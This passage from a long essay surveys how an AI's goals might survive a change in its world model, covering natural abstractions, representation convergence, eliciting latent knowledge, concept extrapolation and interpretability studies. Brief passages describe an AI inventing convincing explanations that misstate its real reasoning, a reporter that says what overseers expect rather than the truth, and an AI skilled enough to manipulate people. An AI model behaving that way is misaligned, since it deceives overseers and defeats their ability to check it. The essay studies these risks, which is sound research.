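| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The agent therefore walks to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. But the match is poor in the middle. An agent that moves right from new square 3 will reach square 4, but predicting the move by mapping to the old model and back with de Blanc's maps gives square 4 a probability of only 36%, and square 5 a probability of 50%. The error does no harm here because the goal concerns an end of the corridor, which the sensor can detect.

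But square 4 of the old corridor was both the right end and the square three steps from the left end. De Blanc mentions a less plausible reading of the goal, in which the agent should stop one square short because the corridor is longer than expected. Suppose the programmers picked square 4 because they had installed a charger three steps from the left wall. They would have written the same utilities, and de Blanc's method would send the agent past the charger. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) recommends separating the form of a goal from its meaning. Here one form has two possible meanings, and the four numbers don't record which one the programmers intended.

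De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it needs too much computation for large models. It also requires both models to have the same sensors and actions, and he leaves open how to handle continuous quantities or time steps of different lengths. *What's a good ontology?* (2015) describes De Blanc's paper as a preliminary attempt whose message is that small changes in ontology should produce nearly equivalent utility functions.

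He justifies the search for a close match on the grounds that both models describe the same reality, so they should resemble it and therefore each other. Learned models may not resemble reality that closely. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) examined three kinds of model that agents learn for control tasks, and found that high reward did not imply a faithful model of the environment's behaviour. An agent can therefore do its job well with a model that contains no good match for its original goal.

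### Three kinds of damage

After its discovery, the corridor agent still has the concepts of square, left and right. The historical revolutions changed more basic concepts, and a goal that depended on those could go wrong in several ways.

Sometimes a term survives with a wider meaning. Suppose an agent's goal is to lay a cable in a straight line between two towns. If the agent learns that space is curved, the shortest path may differ from a path that never turns. It then has to choose between them based on why somebody wanted a straight cable. If the aim was to save cable, the agent should take the shortest path.

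*The Specification Trap* (2025) gives a similar example of a value splitting in two. Developers train an AI to be transparent, meaning that it should explain its reasoning clearly. The AI may later learn to invent clear and convincing explanations that don't describe its actual reasoning. An explanation can then be clear without being honest, and the old training doesn't determine which of the two "transparency" meant. The paper argues that this differs from an ordinary shift in the statistics of the data, which retraining could in principle correct.

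In other cases a goal keeps its meaning but turns out to be unachievable. A mathematician who hoped in 1930 to find a general decision procedure knew exactly what it would have to do, and still knew after Church and Turing proved in 1936 that none exists. A utility function that gives 1 for finding the procedure and 0 otherwise would remain well defined. But it would give an agent no reason to prefer any action, except those that might succeed if Church and Turing had made a mistake. The agent might then devote all its effort to that remote possibility, as the diamond maximiser does with its last 0.1%.

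An agent with a graded goal, such as solving as many problems as possible by mechanical methods, would have useful work to do, as mathematicians did. For example, Alfred Tarski published a procedure in 1948 that decides every statement of elementary algebra and geometry.

A goal is damaged most seriously when it presupposes something that the new theory denies. In *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu (2016) gives a simple example of what he calls a warrantless goal, in which someone asks a system to find their sister but has no sister. We can still describe what success would have looked like. Quantum mechanics doesn't allow even that for the goal of holding an electron perfectly still at an exact point, because it has no state that fits this description, as Newton's mechanics does.

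The natural replacement goal is to keep the uncertainty in both position and momentum small, but the uncertainty relation limits how small both can be at once. Confining the electron to a region half as wide doubles the minimum spread in its speed. The old goal was zero uncertainty in both, which gives no guidance on how to trade one against the other, so someone has to decide how much each matters.

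The damage can even depend on which interpretation of quantum mechanics an agent accepts. In the simplest version of Bohmian mechanics, a particle in its lowest energy state between two walls is at rest at an exact position, although nobody can choose or know where. An agent that accepted this theory would think half of its old goal had been achieved, while one that accepted the Copenhagen interpretation would consider the goal meaningless, even though both would predict the same measurements.

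### Whether human goals survive

All three revolutions left most everyday goals intact. Builders still want square corners, programmers still want their programs to finish, and people still want to know where their keys are.

One likely reason is that people don't use a single model for everything. According to *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025), how a living creature represents a situation depends on what it is trying to do. Someone hailing a taxi pays attention to the type of each approaching vehicle and whether it is free. A physicist who has learned quantum mechanics still uses the concept of a taxi and pays attention to the same things.

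Dai draws a more pessimistic conclusion from similar facts. He thinks people have kept their old ontology and values, and only added some rules for consulting physics in special circumstances. If so, they have never gone through the change that the diamond maximiser faces. The everyday ontology divides the world into oneself, other people and inert matter. In it, pain is a label attached to a person, but a list of particles has no such labels. Dai doubts that this arrangement will keep working if people can someday make many copies of themselves or merge into group minds. Someone who wants to be rich, for instance, would have to decide whether a copy's money counts.

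The three revolutions are only weak evidence that human values are robust, because none of them changed what people meant by "self", "pain" or "other people", the concepts most human goals depend on. People had to give up or revise the goals that did depend on the changed concepts, such as finding a decision procedure.

Religious belief is closer to what people value, and Dai considers whether losing it is a better example. He thinks it is a mild case at most, because a world without gods is just a world in which the number of gods is zero. One reader answered that learning something isn't real is much harder than learning it isn't fundamental. Someone who learns that apples are made of atoms, for example, can go on eating apples.

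The AI researcher Richard Ngo worries that few human values will fit a more sophisticated ontology. In *Which values are stable under ontology shifts?*, he argues that values began as rough rules of thumb, and that it is hard to keep caring about a rule once its concepts look confused. For example, someone who disapproves of betting may struggle to keep disapproving after realising that every action with an uncertain result is a kind of bet.

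Thane Ruthenis replied that people did not stop valuing one another when they learned that human beings are collections of atoms. He suggested that perhaps only what survives such changes should count as a value, but that would make it true by definition that values survive them. Another reader doubted the history, arguing that most people who believed in immortal souls were never persuaded to value human beings on a new basis. Instead, this reader said, they died, and later generations used the same word for a different concept.

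Restating values in a new ontology could also bring people's values closer together or drive them apart. In *Science-informed normativity* (2022), Ngo imagines an egoist who comes to accept the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that personal identity is a matter of degree. The egoist now has a reason to care about others who are partly the same person as the egoist, and so moves closer to the values of someone who cares about everyone's pleasure. Ngo also imagines two people who refuse to coerce others and come to see their own minds as groups of competing parts. One still feels free to force themselves to do unpleasant things, while the other decides that this is also coercion and stops.

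Dai suggests there may be no acceptable way to translate human values into the language of physics. A reader objected that there are probably too many ways. The corridor with the charger fits this objection, and so do the two people who reject coercion, since each found a reasonable translation. But Dai's worry remains, because he wants a translation that isn't arbitrary, and having many to choose from doesn't provide one.

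## Proposals for carrying goals across a change of ontology

The non-arbitrary translation Dai wants would be easier to find if the structure of the world led learners to certain concepts. An AI that adopted a new theory could then recover those concepts in it, and a goal stated in terms of them would still refer to something. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed this idea in the most detail. According to his *natural abstraction hypothesis*, very different minds that learn about our world will arrive at many of the same high-level concepts, because those concepts summarise the information that is useful for prediction.

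### Concepts that two theories must share

Wentworth's main example is gas in a box. Molecules collide constantly, and each collision magnifies any uncertainty about their speeds. *The Plan*, Wentworth's 2025 research update, explains that an observer therefore soon has no useful information about individual molecules. Only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box still help with prediction, and this would also be true for an alien or a superintelligence.

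Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn the idea into a theorem. A *latent* is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations. Take two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as two well-separated regions of the gas. A latent $\Lambda$ is *natural* over them if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** for someone who knows $\Lambda$, learning about $X_1$ gives no further information about $X_2$. In symbols, $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$.
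- **Redundancy:** either part is enough on its own to work out $\Lambda$.

Temperature comes very close to meeting both conditions. It can be measured in either region, and someone who already knows it learns nothing more about the molecules in one region by studying those in the other.

Now suppose Alice and Bob have different theories that make the same predictions about the two regions. Alice's theory includes temperature, while Bob's explains everything the regions have in common by some other latent, perhaps one Alice has never thought of. The theorem guarantees that Bob's latent determines the temperature. If it didn't, some value of his latent would leave open whether the gas is at 20 or 30 degrees. By mediation, the regions are independent given that value, so there would be some chance of finding the first at 20 and the second at 30. But redundancy requires the two regions to have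 the same temperature. So there is a translation from Bob's theory to Alice's, even if Bob has no word for temperature.

No other kind of latent comes with this guarantee. Bob could use a complete description of $X_1$ as his latent, since it trivially accounts for whatever $X_1$ shares with $X_2$. Alice's latent is then a function of Bob's only if $X_1$ alone determines it. Bob could equally use a complete description of $X_2$, so $X_2$ alone must determine Alice's latent too.

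The theorem also holds when its conditions are only approximately met. Suppose somebody tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. The two batches usually have the same majority. Someone who has seen only one batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the other's majority, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

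The theorem implies that the agent's goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature has a translation into its new quantum model, but doesn't provide a method for finding it. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use the two conditions to check whether a concept will survive into theories nobody has thought of yet.

But the guarantee depends on the new theory as well as the old concept. The two theories have to agree in their predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, and the new theory's latent has to account for everything the two parts share. Quantum mechanics fails the second requirement in Bell's experiments, because the results in the two laboratories remain correlated even for someone who knows the pair's quantum state exactly. Many pairs of things have no natural latent. Even when a translation exists, it may not settle what a goal meant. The bonds in a diamond may well be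 a natural latent over different parts of the crystal, but this doesn't determine whether a carbon-14 diamond counts toward the goal.

### Which concepts are likely to be natural

The hypothesis is most plausible for ordinary things. An earlier explainer, *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, treats the general properties of dogs as a natural latent between individual dogs. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that everyday concepts will stay recognisable as AI improves, because there may be no better way to pick out dogs than by the features people already use. Physicists have replaced their basic concepts several times since ancient Greece, but the concept of a dog has hardly changed. The essay does predict that an advanced AI will invent unfamiliar concepts in mathematics and physics, as well as new concepts that make sense only for a particular purpose, as "pawn" does for someone playing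 chess.

Human values may be among the concepts that do not survive a change of ontology. Wentworth's plan is to look through an AI's concepts for a suitable goal and direct the AI's planning towards it. A commenter on Wentworth's update objected that concepts like love and humour may be natural only for minds built like ours. Nothing comparable to the chaos in a gas forces every observer to use a concept of what is funny. An AI that predicts people well would presumably need some concept of what they find funny, so Wentworth's search might still find it. The commenter's other worry is harder to answer. How people would revise their values after long reflection also seems to depend on how human minds work, and an AI may have no ready-made concept of that.

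Critics of the hypothesis doubt that nature alone determines even the concepts of physics. Entropy, for example, measures how many microscopic arrangements look the same at a level of detail that physicists choose. Suppose a wall separates two gases that differ only in a way most instruments can't detect. Someone who can't tell them apart will say that removing the wall changes nothing, while someone with a membrane that lets only one gas through can get useful work out of the mixing. And temperature has no single microscopic basis, since a box of molecules and an oven full of radiation can be equally hot.

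The philosopher Robert Batterman argues that theories rarely turn smoothly into one another. Light of very short wavelength should behave like the straight rays of older optics, but the ray theory predicts infinite brightness where rays bunch together, as in the bright lines on the bottom of a swimming pool. Physicists need a mixture of the ray and wave theories there. Similarly, to state exactly how Einstein's theory of gravity relates to Newton's, mathematicians first rewrote Newton's theory in terms of curved spacetime, which Newton never used.

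These examples count against the claim that every capable mind must divide up the world in the same way. They are less of a problem for the theorem, which assumes that Alice and Bob have already agreed on the two parts of the world. The observer still has to choose those parts, and the choice affects what they find. Regions of a gas a centimetre across each reveal its temperature, but a single molecule doesn't, so someone who divides the gas into molecules won't find temperature by this test. A goal only has to be carried from one particular ontology to another, which may be possible whenever both describe the world at some common scale.

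### What separately trained networks have in common

If the world favours certain concepts, networks that learn from it separately should come to resemble one another. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that they do, and called this the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. A network's *representation* of an input is the list of numbers it computes internally for that input. Huh's team gave vision networks 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. For each captioned picture, they found the ten others with the most similar representations in each of two networks, then counted how many appeared in both lists. The overlap was above chance and larger for more capable language models.

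*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some of the evidence for convergence is a statistical artefact. On many measures, networks with longer lists of numbers look more alike even if they have nothing in common. Networks with more layers also give researchers more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the pictures and counted only the similarity above what the shuffled data produced. The trend towards greater overall similarity then largely disappeared. The networks still matched in which items were near neighbours, but not in how near they were.

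*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replies that this comparison changed two things at once. The measures of overall similarity used exact distances or similarities, while the neighbour measure recorded only which items are close. The paper therefore introduces an overall measure that does not compare distances. For each network, it links all the items into a single tree with the smallest possible total length, then counts the links that two networks' trees share. After the same correction, this measure still generally rose with the networks' capacity. When the lengths of the links also had to match, agreement fell and the trend flattened. So networks seem to converge much more on which things are related than on how closely they are related.

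The size of the collection matters even more. In *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026), the overlap between a vision network and a language model fell from 13.5% to 0.8% when the collection grew from 1,024 items to 15 million. In a small collection, both networks may match a car with the only other car. In a large one, the vision network matches it with a car in the same pose, and the language model with a caption about the same model of car. Overlap stayed stable when the researchers compared the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of network share broad categories but organise the details differently. A goal about cars might therefore carry over between the networks, but a goal that depends on fine distinctions might not.

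The test closest to a change of ontology comes from chemistry. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some read chemical formulas as text, and others take the positions of atoms in space as input. On familiar materials, the models that predicted energies better also had more similar representations. On structures very unlike their training data, nearly all the models produced representations that contained little information. By some measures these representations were even more alike, because they had all lost the same details. Similar representations are therefore not enough to show that networks have found a concept the world favours.

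The networks may also have converged because they learned a shared human point of view from their training data. People took the photographs and wrote the captions, mostly about things that interest people. In Edamadaka and colleagues' comparison, training data influenced a model's representations more than its design did. These results give some reason to expect that current networks contain the concepts people use to state everyday goals. They are weak evidence about an AI that has moved beyond human concepts, since none of the studies tested one.

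### Training a translator on easy cases

Another approach is to train a translator for one particular AI, without assuming that minds converge. The Alignment Research Center described this problem in a 2021 report and called it *eliciting latent knowledge*. Its standard example is an AI that operates a vault containing a diamond. A network called the predictor forecasts what the vault's cameras will show if the AI carries out a plan. But a thief might take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera, so the footage alone doesn't show whether the diamond is safe.

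The predictor's internal calculations may well contain the information that the diamond is gone. A second program, the *reporter*, therefore reads those calculations and answers the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" People train it on cases simple enough for them to judge, but two very different reporters would give the same answers in all of those cases. One translates the information in the predictor's calculations, and the other predicts what a person would say after watching the footage. Only the first gives the right answer about the photograph.

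There is an argument that no method for finding the right reporter could be both safe and useful in general. Suppose a method offers two guarantees. Its reporter never says "yes" when the true answer is "no", though it may wrongly say "no". It also correctly says "yes" to at least one case outside the set it was trained on. People could then proceed as follows:

1. Train a reporter on the easy cases.
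2. Add the new cases where it says "yes" to the training set. The first guarantee ensures that these labels are correct.
3. Train a new predictor, perhaps with different sensors, and use the method to find a new reporter for the larger set.
4. Repeat for as long as the predictors compute something useful about the remaining cases.

If suitable predictors are always available, this process can stop only when it has classified every case correctly. The machine would then have learned from a limited set of easy answers to apply a human concept in situations no human understands.

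That seems too good to be true, because people extend their concepts partly according to what they value. Suppose a surgical robot could turn a dog into its exact mirror image, molecule by molecule. Every organ would look healthy, but the dog would starve because its body couldn't use the food available on Earth. A mirror-image diamond, however, would be as good as the original. To treat these cases differently, a machine would need to know what people want from dogs and diamonds, and the easy answers don't contain that information. The argument's proponents conclude that such a method is probably impossible, though they admit they have no formal proof.

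Some commenters replied that the reporter doesn't need an answer for every case. It could say "ambiguous" if someone had taken the diamond apart and reassembled it atom by atom. The AI would then choose only plans that lead to a clear "yes". This would make the reporter useful without requiring it to extend human concepts indefinitely. But the reporter would have to recognise which cases are ambiguous, and someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would see nothing ambiguous about the dog.

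Others doubted that the repetition would work. A vault with 500 on–off controls has $2^{500}$ possible settings, so adding cases one at a time would take far longer than the age of the universe. Errors would also build up. If each new label has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that 5,000 labels are all correct is less than 1%. The improvements could also all be trivial. Suppose a program classifies essays by whether they are about astrology, and each improvement lets it ignore one more blank space at the end of an essay. Every version would handle some cases that the last one couldn't, but the program would never get better at classifying essays that are harder to understand.

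The proponents answered that a process can be impractically slow and still show what the guarantees imply. They are right, but the error problem is more serious, because their argument needs a reporter that never wrongly says "yes", and no realistic training method promises that. The argument therefore works best against a perfect guarantee, and a translator that is usually right and often declines to answer could still exist. But *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* points out that a translator that works well might fail when the AI develops new concepts, so it would have to handle those too.

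### Valuing events instead of complete worlds

Part of the trouble in an ontological crisis is that a utility function usually scores complete states of the world. Abram Demski has argued for using a theory of preference by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, which doesn't need complete states. In the *Jeffrey–Bolker framework*, an agent gives a probability $P$ and a desirability $V$ to events, such as "the room is warm this evening". If events $A$ and $B$ can't both happen, then

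$$V(A \text{ or } B) = \frac{P(A)\,V(A) + P(B)\,V(B)}{P(A) + P(B)}$$

The value of an event is the average value of the ways it could happen, weighted by their probabilities. In Bolker's version, every event with a positive probability divides into more specific ones, so there is no most detailed level of description. An agent can value a warm room without deciding whether the room ultimately consists of atoms, fields or something nobody has discovered.

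This also helps with goals whose success no program could check. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button at some point in an endless future. As with a program that hasn't halted yet, waiting for any finite time can't prove that no one will ever press it, so no program can calculate the utility of every complete history. But the agent can still assign a probability and a value to the event "someone eventually presses the button".

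When the agent discovers a finer distinction, its old values limit the new ones without determining them. Suppose it gives "there is a diamond here" a value of 10, then learns about isotopes and estimates that 1% of the diamonds it might find are carbon-14. It could value both kinds at 10, or ordinary diamonds at 10.1 and carbon-14 diamonds at 0.1, since the weighted average is 10 either way. The agent doesn't break down as the diamond maximiser does, but somebody still has to choose between these valuations. The framework is less helpful in a reconstruction. Quantum mechanics has no event in which an electron has both an exact position and an exact momentum, so if the agent valued that event, the new theory has no corresponding event to assign the value to.

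### Asking when a concept splits

Stuart Armstrong's *concept extrapolation* leaves such choices to people. Suppose an AI decides who may fly at a paragliding event. In its training examples, all the qualified pilots had both a licence and plenty of experience, and the unqualified ones had neither. Then an experienced pilot arrives from abroad without a local licence. The AI should notice that the licence rule and the experience rule now give different answers, keep both as possible meanings of "qualified", and ask the organisers which they want. Until they reply, it can act only in ways that both rules allow. The same approach would help in de Blanc's longer corridor, where the agent could ask whether its goal was the right-hand end or the charger three steps from the left.

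Any set of examples fits infinitely many rules. If the unqualified pilots were called John, Sarah and Kelly, the AI could also ask whether the organisers object to those names. It needs some sense of which distinctions matter to people, or it will ask far too many questions and may still miss the important ones. People must also know enough to answer well, since a dog owner who knew nothing about mirror-image molecules might approve the operation.

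### Supervising what people can follow or confine

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks this dependence on human understanding limits how far people can safely guide an AI as it acquires new ideas. In his view, people can supervise a new idea if it has little effect on the world, if they understand it and its consequences, or if they can confine its influence. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, is an example of confinement. Nobody knows exactly why it makes each move, but it only plays a narrow kind of game. Science is at the other extreme, because scientists keep changing how they think to explain an ever wider range of things.

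Supervising ideas one at a time may not be enough either. The pieces of knowledge needed to build a weapon from household junk could each be harmless until someone combined them. A familiar ability can also become unmanageable as it improves. People cope with one another's skill at reading minds and motives, but an AI with much more of that skill might be able to manipulate anyone. Changes throughout a mind are harder to supervise than separate additions because there is no single part to watch. Benson-Tilsen presents all this as an early sketch and doesn't offer a test for which ideas people could supervise.

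His most worrying suggestion is that confinement can fail even when the barrier around a concept holds, because the rest of the mind may rebuild the concept elsewhere. For example, if someone deleted the predicate "parent" from the logic program that invented it but left the facts about mothers and fathers, the program could easily invent it again under another name the next time it had to explain grandparents. The more useful a concept is, the more reason a learner has to rebuild it. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, the concepts that translate most reliably between minds may therefore be the hardest to keep out of a mind.

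## What concepts trained networks contain

Anyone who wants to translate a goal into a network's concepts, or to keep a concept out of the network, first has to find out which concepts it has. This is hard because a network computes thousands of internal numbers for each input, and none of them is labeled.

### How to recognise a learned concept

An internal variable would be good evidence of a learned concept if the designers did not supply it, the network used it in its calculations, and it carried over to new tasks.

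Researchers often begin by *probing*. They record the network's internal numbers for many inputs and look for a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, that predicts some quantity from those numbers. A score called $R^2$ measures the fit. It is 1 if the predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average. Bai and colleagues found the running sum in their multiplication network this way.

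But a probe can also pick up information that the network never uses. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a probe may be able to predict several different descriptions of a situation from the same internal numbers, but can't show which one the network relies on. Results can also depend on how researchers describe what they are looking for. In networks trained on the board game Othello, probe results depend on whether researchers describe a disc as black or white, or as belonging to the player whose turn it is.

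Researchers use *intervention* to test whether the network uses a variable. They change the variable and check whether the output changes as it should. For example, if they raise the number that seems to represent a planet's distance from the Sun, the network should predict that the planet moves more slowly. In a *transfer* test, they briefly train the network on a few examples of a new task and see how it generalises. A network that already has the right concept should need few examples, and its mistakes should be consistent with that concept.

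Some philosophers set a higher standard for having a concept. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, draws on research with a parrot called Alex, who could say whether two unfamiliar objects differed in colour or in shape. On one account, an animal has the concept of red only if it can also represent a contrasting colour and two contrasting properties of another kind, such as round and square, and can combine them. Boge thinks networks have only "functional concept proxies", which serve many of the same functions as concepts but fail in ways that real concepts would not. A network could therefore pass a transfer test and still lack a concept in his sense.

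### Concepts that were new only to the network

In 2020 Raban Iten and colleagues described SciNet, a network that has to compress its observations into a few internal numbers before it answers a question about them. In one test, they gave it simulated directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and trained it to predict later ones. From Earth, Mars usually appears to drift one way against the stars, but sometimes it turns back for a few weeks. They allowed SciNet two internal numbers and required each to change by a constant amount each week.

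Seen from the Sun, Earth moves about 6.9 degrees a week and Mars about 3.7 degrees, both fairly steadily. After training, SciNet's two numbers were combinations of the two planets' Sun-centred angles, although its data contained only Earth-centred ones. The requirement that the numbers change steadily largely explains this result, since few other descriptions of the two planets satisfy it.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues took apart a small transformer that had learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. Their network used 113 numbers instead of 12, but its method also works on an ordinary clock:

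1. Turn each number into an angle. Nine o'clock is 270 degrees and five o'clock is 150 degrees.
2. Combine the angles. The total is 420 degrees, which is 60 degrees past a full turn.
3. Score every possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and the total. Two o'clock is at 60 degrees, so it gets the highest possible score of 1.

With 113 numbers, the two answers next to the right one would score 0.998, almost as high as the right answer. The network therefore repeated the calculation with several "hands" that turn at different speeds, so an answer that was nearly right for one hand would be clearly wrong for another. It represented the angles by their sines and cosines, called Fourier components. When the researchers removed the components the network used, its performance collapsed, while removing the others did no harm.

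Nobody had supplied Sun-centred angles to SciNet or Fourier components to the transformer, but the researchers could recognise both because people had known them for centuries. CATS Net, a more recent network, forms its own concepts from images and can pass them to other networks, which don't need retraining on the original data. Xinhua's *Chinese Researchers Create Neural Network for Modeling Human Concept Formation* (2026) reports that these concepts also closely match human ones.

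### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero taught itself chess without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes still found many human chess concepts in its network. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; published in *PNAS* in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people did not have.

Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many continuations and compares them. Schut and colleagues assumed that it prefers one line of play to another because the preferred line contains more of some concept or avoids something. They recorded the network's internal numbers along both lines and looked for weights that gave the preferred line a higher total at every step. Suppose the numbers at one step are 2, 5 and 1 in the preferred line and 2, 3 and 4 in the rejected one. The weights 0, 1 and 0 then give totals of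 5 and 3, so the middle number may stand for the concept. The method favours weights that are mostly zero, to keep each concept simple. To find advanced ideas, the researchers used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move.

This produced many candidate concepts, and most were useless. Some applied to only one position, and others were already familiar to chess players. The researchers tested whether each candidate was teachable. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained another student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

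To test for novelty, the researchers ran the network on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if the patterns of internal activity from AlphaZero's games could reproduce its weights more accurately than the patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the concepts left after the first test, so only about 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both.

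Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated the surviving concepts. After studying AlphaZero's moves, they tried further positions. Schut and colleagues report that all four improved, choosing AlphaZero's moves more often than before. In one of the positions, most players would capture with a rook and continue attacking on the king's side. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to the back row to regroup on the other side.

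The study's main achievement was finding useful concepts without knowing in advance what to look for. But four players are too few to show how much of the improvement came from the particular concepts. The student network also got somewhat better at random positions after studying a single concept, so part of the grandmasters' improvement may have come from seeing AlphaZero's style of play.

The novelty test is also limited, because it shows only that a pattern is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. People may already have had a way to describe the pattern. Schut and colleagues observe that the new concepts often combine familiar chess ideas in ways that go against traditional principles. These concepts therefore resemble the fork, which can be defined using the rules of chess but changes what a player notices.

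### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

Vafa and colleagues got a much less encouraging result with planets. They trained a transformer to predict planets' positions in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits very accurately, by describing them as ellipses, but Isaac Newton later explained them with a force that also applies to falling apples and tides. The researchers wanted to know whether the network had learned about this force or only how to predict orbits.

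According to Newton, the force between a planet and its star is

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The researchers trained the network further on 1% of the correct forces in our own solar system and asked it for the rest. Many of its answers were wrong. They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used a program that searches for a formula to summarise its answers. Five samples of systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. Three of the formulas did not contain the distance at all. One of these was

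$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1))$$

The examples contained enough information to find the right law. When the researchers gave a simple learning method the masses, relative positions and relative velocities directly, the same search recovered Newton's formula from that method's answers in all five samples.

The network's answers followed no single simple law, which matters more than the strange formulas themselves. The search always returns some formula, however irregular the answers are, so the network probably did not contain a rule about the cosine of a cosine.

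The Othello networks suggest that a network may instead learn only as much about the board as it needs to predict the next move. They almost always proposed legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained one of them further to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, it often put discs in the wrong places, yet its board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. Training on Othello games still helped with other tasks. A transformer trained on them could learn to identify which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one that started from scratch.

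Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models from 2025 some planetary positions and a few force values, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the missing values were poor. This small test is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

### How a network can learn forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 intervals and represented each interval by its own list of numbers, initially random. The network had to learn from examples which intervals were next to each other, such as 3,000 and 3,001, and it learned this only roughly. A probe recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds.

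Liu and colleagues used ordinary continuous coordinates instead. They also added random errors to the positions during training, which taught the network to recover from its own small mistakes. With these changes the network predicted well, but what it learned depended on how many earlier positions it could see:

| Earlier positions visible | Fit of probes for the shape of the ellipse | Fit of probes for the force |
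| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

A network that sees 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve, as Kepler did. Two positions are not enough for that. If no force acted on the planet, it would carry on in a straight line at the same speed, and its next position would be $2r_t - r_{t-1}$, where $r_t$ is its present position and $r_{t-1}$ the one before. Gravity adds a correction:

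$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + a\,(\Delta t)^2$$

Here $\Delta t$ is the time between positions and $a$ is the planet's acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. The acceleration is the only quantity the network still has to work out, so it learns to compute it.

The network with the longer memory made more accurate predictions, so training that rewards only accuracy gave no reason to prefer Newton's concept to Kepler's. To get Newton's concept, the researchers had to remove the information that made ellipses the easier solution.

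This is good evidence that an ordinary transformer can represent forces, but Liu and colleagues simplified the problem. All their planets orbited a star of the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position, whereas Vafa and colleagues' network also had to handle different masses. The evidence also comes from probes rather than transfer to a new task. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers must know what they are looking for before they can probe for it.

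Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, returned to a transfer test in November. They kept the 7,000 intervals but gave the network other kinds of help. Some versions were also trained to predict the planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Over five training runs, this cut the average squared error of later positions by more than 80%.

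Learning forces was harder. The most successful version represented positions relative to the star and was trained to predict how its own internal numbers would change as the planet moved. After further training on 25 force values per orbit, the directions of its predicted forces scored an average of 0.54, where 1 is a perfect match with the true direction and 0 means a right angle to it. The plain network scored 0.34. These scores correspond to errors of about 57 and 70 degrees, so even the better version had only partly learned which way gravity pulls. The comparison also uses only one training run of each version.

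Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to a network's concepts. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) reports that Mullainathan still doubts that AI models can infer a general law from sparse data. The article recommends also judging AI systems by how simple their theories are and how much they explain.

### Whether designers' assumptions rule out new concepts

Liu and colleagues controlled whether the network learned ellipses or forces by choosing how much input it could use. Some philosophers argue that such choices prevent machine learning from producing any deeply new concept. Champion's *Strong Novelty Regained* describes the dispute and argues against their view.

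One of her opponents, Emanuele Ratti, distinguished three grades of novelty in a 2020 paper about biology. The weakest is adding another model to an accepted family of models. A stronger one is changing the family itself, for example by revising a biological mechanism. The strongest is changing the background concepts that biologists use to describe what they study.

Ratti thinks machine learning cannot reach the strongest grade. If people label the training examples, the labels express concepts they already have. If the network groups unlabelled examples, people need existing concepts to interpret the groups. He thinks machine learning cannot reach even the middle grade in practice, because biologists use accepted theory to decide whether a surprising result is reliable.

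Champion answers that a label can identify something without explaining it. If researchers train a network to predict where aftershocks will follow an earthquake, the labels record only whether an aftershock happened at each place, not how the main earthquake and its aftershocks are related. Labels can also contain very little theory. Particle physicists can label data as "background" or "anomaly" and then search the anomalies for traces of unknown particles.

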